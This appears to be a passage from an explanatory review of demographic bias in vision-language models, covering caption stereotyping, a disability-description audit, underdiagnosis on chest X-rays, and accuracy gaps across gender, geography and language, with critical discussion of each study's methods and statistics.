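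To test for stereotyping, they checked whether captions mention a visible object as often for one group as for another. For each of up to 500 kinds of object, they fitted a statistical model that used the size and position of the objects in the picture, and the perceived gender or skin tone of the largest person, to predict whether the caption names that object. If gender or skin tone still makes a difference after accounting for size and position, the system may be treating the object as more worth mentioning for some people. Captions mentioned ties less often when the largest person was a woman, and dresses less often when the largest person was a man.

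This catches omissions that a list of bad words could not. But it can't detect a false claim about someone, and it doesn't account for who is wearing the object. Some of the unmentioned dresses were worn by people in the background, whose clothes a description can reasonably leave out. The researchers found differences for 23 kinds of object by gender and 20 by skin tone. If they tested all 500 at the usual 5% level, chance alone could produce about 25 differences, so the individual cases are more persuasive than the totals.

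### Telling an assistant that someone may be disabled

In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (January 2026), Panda, Yadav and Malviya varied the prompt but kept the image the same. They gave 15 assistants 200 generated images of people at work or in everyday activities, and first asked each assistant to "Describe the person in the image". They then repeated the request nine times per image, each time adding that the person may have a disability from a different category, such as hearing impairments or learning disorders. This gave 1,800 pairs of descriptions per assistant.

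A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared the descriptions in each pair without seeing the picture. It looked for four things:

- speculation about abilities, feelings or limitations that the neutral description doesn't support
- stereotypes of inspiration, such as calling someone "brave" for doing ordinary work
- framing that pities people or reduces them to a deficit, such as "suffers from"
- refusal to describe the person

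The table shows how often each occurred in six of the assistants and on average across all 15.

| Assistant | Speculation | Stereotype | Pity or deficit | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 0% | 0% | 41.7% |
| Grok 4 | 36.8% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Aya Vision (open version) | 75.3% | 10.3% | 13.8% | 12.3% |
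| Gemma 3 4B | 94.3% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| All 15 | 44.3% | 3.1% | 3.6% | 9.1% |

Speculation was far more common than pity or praise, and some of it was absurd. One assistant was told that a man holding a cup might have a speech impairment. It cited his "slurred speech" as evidence, although it had only a still picture.

The assistants speculated most often for sensory and cognitive disorders such as autism (72.6%) and least often for genetic and developmental disorders such as Down syndrome (23.4%). But they also refused most often for genetic and developmental disorders, which left fewer responses in which they could speculate.

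The 44% doesn't measure how often assistants speculate about disabled people in ordinary use. No picture showed a disability, and the prompt asked the assistant to consider one, which encourages it to look for signs. Panda and colleagues also had no comparison prompt, such as one adding that the person may be left-handed, so we can't tell how much of the speculation is specific to disability. The judge may also have counted a correct detail as speculation if the neutral description left it out.

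Two people checked the judge on 120 descriptions, all about vision impairment. The judge agreed well with them on speculation (kappa = 0.72) and better on the other measures. The study's separate sentiment scores are less trustworthy because the main results show GPT-4o's descriptions becoming less positive in 86% of pairs, while an appendix that uses the same threshold gives 29%.

Adding a sentence that asked for a factual, neutral description without assumptions or stereotypes reduced speculation from 39.1% to 4.0% in Claude Haiku 4.5, from 40.9% to 1.3% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 94.3% to 31.9% in Gemma 3 4B. Stereotypes and pity almost disappeared. Similar instructions had a much weaker effect on the older models that Howard and colleagues tested, though the two studies measured different things. Refusals fell or stayed about the same in every assistant except GPT-4o mini, where they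 seem to have almost doubled. However, GPT-4o mini's results with the added sentence are nearly identical to GPT-4o's, which suggests a copying error.

### Whether speculation or literal description is worse

Panda and colleagues also found that when the prompt mentioned a disability, the assistants speculated more about White people and described Black people more literally. They speculated most about White men and least about Black women. White people also received slightly more pity and inspirational praise. The paper's text gives the direction of these differences but not their sizes. It also states that stereotypes and framing fall most heavily on Black women, which is inconsistent with the finding on pity and praise.

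By the audit's standard, White people fared worse. If someone is working at a desk, describing them as "withdrawn and tense" because they may have a mental illness is false or at least unfounded. Describing the desk, the computer and the clothes avoids that harm. In a workplace profile, the literal description would be better for both the reader and the colleague described.

But a literal description can also mean that the model attributes less of an inner life to the person. Psychologists treat denying people thoughts and feelings as a form of dehumanisation, and Wolfe, Yang and colleagues found something similar in CLIP's responses to partly clothed women. Results from Howard and colleagues hint that assistants do this more to some racial groups than others. When asked to invent a backstory for the person in the picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote three times as much about White women as about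 Indian women. A story is supposed to imagine the person's thoughts, so a shorter and flatter one treats that person worse.

The answer therefore depends on the task. Panda and colleagues asked for descriptions, so the speculation about White people is the clearer fault, and making the assistants speculate equally about Black people would not improve them. The literal descriptions of Black people would become worrying if the same assistants gave them less personality in stories or left out feelings that their faces plainly show. Comparing the neutral descriptions by race would be a first step.

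### Unintended differences between the images

The method requires images that differ only in the intended trait, but some differ in other ways. When asked for a "football player", Stable Diffusion drew American football for White, Black and Latino people but soccer for Indian, Asian and Middle Eastern people. If an assistant described the first group as more aggressive, the helmets could be the reason rather than race. In pictures of barbers, the generator often applied the requested race to the customer instead of the barber. Before the last filter, it failed to draw a woman in 12% of the images meant to show Middle Eastern women, compared with 1% to 5% for other races.

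The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann has raised a deeper objection to this method as used in studies of discrimination. She argues that race isn't a detachable part of a person, so nobody can change it and keep the rest of that person's life the same. Howard and colleagues accept this for people but reply that they are changing images, where everything else can stay the same.

The reply is only partly convincing. To make a face "Black", a generator has to produce a particular skin colour, features and hair, and these reflect its default depiction of Black people. The test then measures how an assistant responds to that depiction. The result is still useful because real photographs carry many of the same cues, but it may not apply to every Black person. Chen and colleagues alter only the face in real photographs, which prevents the change of sport but not this problem.

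### When descriptions should differ

Identical descriptions are sometimes the wrong goal. If two pictures differ only in whether the person uses a wheelchair, identical descriptions leave out something visible and probably important. Panda and colleagues draw on disability-rights, journalism and accessibility guidelines for a more sensible rule, which is to mention a disability factually when it is visible or needed to understand the scene.

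One of their corrections could work against this rule. They trained two small models to prefer the neutral caption whenever the judge objected to the one written with a disability in mind. This reduced speculation, but the preferred caption in every such pair came from a prompt that didn't mention disability, so a model could learn to omit disability altogether. The researchers leave tests with visible signs of disability, such as assistive devices, to future work.

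Hirota and colleagues similarly argue that in stories for users who attach a photograph, the character may share the user's gender, but the user's appearance shouldn't decide the character's job. In their tests, health workers appeared more often in stories for Black users and lawyers in stories for White users. A few open models from 2025 also varied the difficulty of their explanations by gender much more than GPT-5 did. InternVL3-14B had the highest bias score for this, at 14.4 out of 100, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.

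Of the chess player's five keywords, "poor" and "stupid" break these rules because the picture doesn't support them. The picture does support "overweight", "White" and "male", but whether they belong in the answer depends on what the user wants to know. A blind user asking about a photograph of a civil-rights march may need to know the marchers' race, but one asking whether a surgeon is wearing gloves doesn't need to know the surgeon's race. An assistant should apply the same rule to everyone, so if it mentions a Black marcher's race, it should also mention a White marcher's.

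## Unequal accuracy: chest X-rays, household objects and photographs of men and women

A model can be less accurate for some groups than for others even if its output demeans no one. When a correct answer has practical value, as a diagnosis does, people who get fewer correct answers suffer an allocative harm. A demographic default is one possible cause of the gap. The model may also have been trained on too few examples of a group, or the group's images may be harder to interpret. Each cause needs a different remedy.

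### Missed disease on chest X-rays

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a version of CLIP trained further on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without being given a list of diagnoses. To look for pneumonia, it compares an X-ray with "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and counts the disease as present if the score passes a threshold. The researchers used about 859,000 X-rays from five collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Only two, MIMIC from Boston and CheXpert from Stanford, record patients' race.

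The study's main measure is underdiagnosis, which means judging an ill person to be healthy. For any disease, the rate is the number of false negatives divided by the number of people who have the disease. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients in each group:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 200 |
| Missed (false negatives) | 20 | 60 |
| Underdiagnosis rate | 10% | 30% |
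| Healthy patients | 800 | 800 |
| False alarms | 120 | 80 |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 86% |

The system makes 140 mistakes in each group, so its accuracy is the same for both, but it misses three times as many ill people in group 2. Having fewer false alarms in that group doesn't help the 40 extra patients who go untreated.

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had used this measure on conventional models trained with disease labels, and found more underdiagnosis in historically underserved groups. Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with three board-certified radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. For three conditions, the model separated ill from healthy patients about as well as the radiologists, or better. But its gaps in missed disease by sex, age and race were larger than the radiologists',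 especially between White men and Black women, and the overall scores did not show this.

The paper reports p-values as small as about 10⁻²⁰⁶ for these differences, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The p-values probably come from comparing 1,000 random resamplings of the same images, and more resamplings would shrink them further without adding any patients. If the 666 images have the same racial mix as CheXpert as a whole, only about 36 show Black patients. About 15 of those patients would be women, and fewer still would have any given disease.

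The analysis of MIMIC is much larger. CheXzero wrongly labelled ill patients "no finding" more often if they were female, Black or aged 18 to 40, and the rate was higher still for Black women. The rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. The group sizes are for the whole collection. MIMIC also supplied CheXzero's training data, so this isn't an independent test, but Yang and colleagues found similar patterns in other collections and in a second model, KAD.

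The analysis of the Spanish collection covered 48 findings that CheXzero could detect reasonably well. For 31 of them, the rate of missed cases differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women. For 45, it differed by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The largest age gap was 100 points, for tracheostomy tubes, but only 163 images showed one, and perhaps 14 of those came from the younger group.

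### What could explain the gaps

A shortage of data explains little of this. MIMIC has about as many images of people over 80 (53,935) as of people aged 18 to 40 (49,353), but CheXzero underdiagnosed the younger group far more. Women are also well represented, with 48% of the images. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) found the same mismatch between amount of data and performance in models that write whole X-ray reports. White patients are by far the largest racial group in MIMIC, but none of the models compared wrote its best reports for them. The best reports were almost always for Black patients, the group that CheXzero underdiagnosed. Both results can be true, because a model's reports for one group can match radiologists' reports more closely on average and still omit serious disease more often.

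A model is also unlikely to learn a default from captions, since radiology reports seldom mention a patient's race or sex, but it can still infer these from the image. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CheXzero's embeddings of 480 X-rays, balanced by age, sex and race. Given one Black patient and one patient of another race, the classifier would rank the Black patient as more likely to be Black 78% of the time. Three radiologists did only slightly better than guessing. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes how a model could use such information as a shortcut, judging disease partly by the patient's group. But a model doesn't necessarily use this information for diagnosis just because its embeddings contain it.

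The gaps between groups were smaller for radiologists than for the model. This is some evidence against the explanation that certain groups' X-rays are harder to read, because radiologists should then have missed more disease in those groups too. The evidence is limited, since the comparison used only 666 images. X-rays can also differ in ways that affect software more than radiologists. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that the way an X-ray is taken affects how well AI recognises race, and that correcting for this reduces underdiagnosis bias.

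Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) raised the most serious objection to the 2021 study in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*. They pointed out that disease is more common in some groups than in others. In CheXpert, 7% of White women and 9% of Black women over 40 are labelled "no finding", compared with 15% and 21% of those under 40. A model that has learned these frequencies will be more likely to predict "healthy" for young women, especially young Black women. With one threshold for everybody, it will miss more disease in those groups and raise fewer false alarms. Yang and colleagues found this pattern, with less overdiagnosis in groups that had more underdiagnosis.

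The labels may be biased as well. If doctors overlooked disease in Black women, some ill women are recorded as healthy. A model that repeated the doctors' mistakes would look fair when tested on those records, and one that correctly detected the disease would appear to make errors. CheXpert's test images and the Vietnamese collection are better evidence because radiologists labelled them directly, whereas software extracted MIMIC's labels from the reports.

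Missed disease harms patients whatever the cause, but the remedy differs. If the threshold is at fault, hospitals could set different thresholds for different groups, whereas biased labels require doctors to read the images again. Comparing how often the model misses disease in each group, at equal false-alarm rates, would help to show whether it is less accurate on some groups' X-rays or just has an unsuitable threshold for them.

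In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) removed the difference in frequency by choosing 6,048 questions about X-rays so that each combination of sex, age band and finding had 72 images with the finding and 72 without. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no gap by sex or age in the open models they tested. This fits the view that unequal frequencies cause much of the problem. However, they didn't test CheXzero, their data don't record race, and their test could reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more. They also made 16 demographic comparisons, too few to examine each of the seven findings separately in every model.

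That omission matters because their main result is that averages hide failures on particular findings. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL missed all 432 collapsed lungs, so neither had a demographic gap on that finding. A third model, Lingshu, found 67% of the collapsed lungs.

### Attempts to close the gap, and who pays

Yang and colleagues added the patient's demographic group to the text, as in "The female patient has pneumonia". This narrowed the gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia.

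Bhosale and colleagues developed FairLLaVA, which uses a small classifier to remove signs of the patient's age, sex and race from the model's internal representation, much as Prompt Array uses its adversary. Training still rewards accurate reports. The table compares FairLLaVA with LLaVA-Rad, an existing report-writing model, and with resampling, which shows the model examples from scarce groups more often. RadGraph measures how well the findings in a report match the radiologist's, and GREEN scores reports based on clinically significant errors. The gaps are between the best-served and worst-served groups.

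| Measure | LLaVA-Rad | Resampling | FairLLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph, race gap | 6.2 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| RadGraph, age gap | 20.0 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| RadGraph, sex gap | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| RadGraph, overall score | 29.8 | 25.6 | 28.5 |
| GREEN, race gap | 8.0 | 15.3 | 10.0 |
| GREEN, age gap | 16.9 | 16.1 | 12.3 |
| GREEN, sex gap | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| GREEN, overall score | 35.8 | 34.6 | 34.3 |

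FairLLaVA narrowed five of the six gaps, but the race gap measured by GREEN grew, and the reports were slightly worse overall. Resampling nearly doubled that race gap, which is further evidence that scarce data isn't the main cause.

Correcting for one trait could also widen the gaps for others. Bhosale and colleagues measured each gap between patients who were alike in the other two traits. Correcting for age alone cut the RadGraph age gap from 10.4 to 8.2 but raised the race gap from 3.6 to 4.1 and the sex gap from 1.2 to 1.6. Correcting for all three traits together lowered every gap, to 7.3 for age, 3.3 for race and 1.1 for sex.

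The paper ranks models by their overall score divided by one plus the gap between groups. This is meant to prevent a uniformly bad model from looking fair, but it doesn't always work. When GREEN scores are compared by race, Qwen2.5-7B gets 16.1 / (1 + 1.9) = 5.6 and FairLLaVA gets 34.3 / (1 + 10.0) = 3.1, although FairLLaVA's reports score more than twice as high. Writing the same percentages as fractions reverses the order, to 0.16 for Qwen and 0.31 for FairLLaVA, so a hospital can't rely on this ranking to choose a model.

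In *FairEnc*, Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026) addressed race, gender, ethnicity and language together in a model for detecting glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The clinical notes in their data often state the patient's group, including "white". They had a language model remove these details from each note and write five more versions with random demographic details, such as a different race or age. They then trained the text encoder to represent all versions of a note similarly, so that the patient's demographics would not affect its output. The training also aimed to keep the patient's group out of the image encoder's representations.

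Elhabebe and colleagues report smaller gaps between groups and strong diagnostic performance on a public dataset, but describe accuracy on a second dataset only as competitive. One of their two fairness measures compares the share of each group that the model diagnoses with glaucoma. The other measures error rates and is the better guide, because if glaucoma is more common in one group, equal shares would mean missing cases in that group or raising false alarms elsewhere.

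Chatbots can show gaps in accuracy even when the image stays the same. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* gave 286 published cases to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with eight combinations of race and sex. Only the stated group changed, so scarcer or harder images can't explain the differences. With a basic prompt, the study found ten significant demographic differences. When the models were asked to reason step by step, it found none, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. Black patients were the group with lower accuracy in four of the ten differences. With four racial and ethnic groups, chance would give two or three, so this is weak evidence that Black patients fare worst.

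Newer systems may need correction in more than one place. *DUCX* (2026) audits X-ray agents, in which a language model calls separate tools, and attributes the gaps between groups to tool exposure, transitions between tools and the language model's reasoning.

### The same objects beside men and women

In an early test on everyday pictures, Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023) examined whether models recognise objects equally well when they appear with men and with women. Their paper, *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups*, covers CLIP and two systems built on it: Detic, which draws boxes around objects, and LSeg, which labels every pixel. They used 25,215 photographs that showed either men or women, and 408 kinds of object that appeared at least 50 times with each gender.

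For each object, they calculated average precision separately for the two sets of photographs. For neckties, for example, they ranked the photographs by how confident the model was that each contained one. At each photograph that did contain a necktie, they calculated the share of photographs ranked so far that contained one, then averaged these shares. All three models scored higher for neckties in pictures of men. Scores for other objects were higher in pictures of women, so the average over all objects was similar for both genders.

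Hall and colleagues then checked whether word embeddings were biased in the same direction. They used word2vec, an older model trained only on news text, and measured whether each object's name lay closer to male or female words. The direction matched for many of the objects with the largest gaps. They take this as a sign that language contributes to the bias, but they don't report how well the size of one bias predicts the size of the other.

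Both patterns could also arise simply because average precision depends on how common an object is. If neckties appear in 5% of the men's photographs and 0.5% of the women's, a model that ranks photographs at random will score about 5% for men and 0.5% for women. Requiring 50 examples from each gender doesn't remove this difference. Neckties are also mentioned more often with men in the news, so word2vec would match the gaps even if CLIP recognised ties equally well on men and women. Repeating the test with the same proportion of ties in both sets would show how much of the gap comes from a difference in recognition.

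Hall and colleagues found other causes when they looked at the pictures. Annotators had labelled some women's halter swimsuits, which tie at the neck, as "neckties". Hair was probably easier to recognise in pictures of women because it was longer and more prominent. The first cause is a labelling error and the second makes the men's pictures harder, so neither is a default about women.

### Homes and landmarks outside the West

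Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, provide better evidence about causes because they changed the training data and trained the models again. Developers often keep only images with English captions. Like the CLIP-based filtering behind LAION-400M, this removes much of the non-Western web. The researchers trained SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP, on English captions only, on captions from around the world, and on the same worldwide images with the captions translated into English. Every model saw 10 billion image-text pairs, so the amount of training can't explain the differences. These are averages over three training runs:

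| Test | English only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects in 63 countries | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal. These mistakes look like a Western default, which scarce data appears to have caused, since adding the missing images and captions corrected them. Choosing a model by its ImageNet score would have meant picking the one that was worst at recognizing foreign landmarks.

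The photographs of household objects come from the Dollar Street collection, which records each home's monthly income. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of the objects in the poorest homes, with incomes of up to $200, and 62.4% in the richest. Training on translated worldwide data reduced this gap from 32.5 points to 27.4. The remaining gap may exist because the data still contains too few pictures of poor homes, since poor people put fewer photographs online in any language. The pictures may also be darker, or the objects may fit the labels less well, because the researchers matched them to ImageNet's categories, which lean towards Western goods. Having people from the same countries name the objects would help to separate these explanations, but the study didn't do this.

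Accuracy on household objects fell for North America and Europe but rose elsewhere, most of all in Africa and South America. Pouget and colleagues avoided most of the loss on ImageNet by training on translated worldwide data first and on English captions for the last sixth of training. That model scored 70.3% on ImageNet, almost the same as the English-only model, but only 45.9% on landmarks, losing most of the gain there. Mixing the two kinds of data equally throughout training gave 69.7% on ImageNet and 48.3% on landmarks, a better tradeoff for anyone who serves users outside the West.

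### CLIP in other languages

Users worldwide also need models that understand their languages. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tested three multilingual versions of CLIP (M-CLIP, NLLB-CLIP and CAPIVARA-CLIP) in ten languages. They measured stereotypes rather than accuracy, pairing faces from FairFace and PATA with translated texts about crime, trustworthiness and power. They conclude that every model has more gender bias than its English-only counterpart, that bias is worst where captions are scarce, and that grammatical gender makes it worse.

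The tables don't support these conclusions well. The text gives NLLB-CLIP a gender skew of 2.58 for crime in English, eleven times that of the original CLIP, but the detailed table lists 2.58 as the skew for race. The gender skew in that table is 0.07, lower than in any of the English-only models. For M-CLIP, the table's figures for gender and crime on FairFace average 0.11 in the three languages with grammatical gender and 0.51 in the three without it, the reverse of the stated pattern.

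The results vary widely between languages. On FairFace, NLLB-CLIP's race skew for crime is 0.13 in Spanish and 17.27 in Finnish. The faces were the same in every language, so harder images can't be the reason. Scarce captions can't be the whole reason either, because the skew is only 0.49 in Xhosa, which has far fewer captions than English. The translations may be partly to blame, since a language model produced them and only a few were checked. A company that offers image search in Finnish would learn little about its product from a test in English or an average over ten languages.
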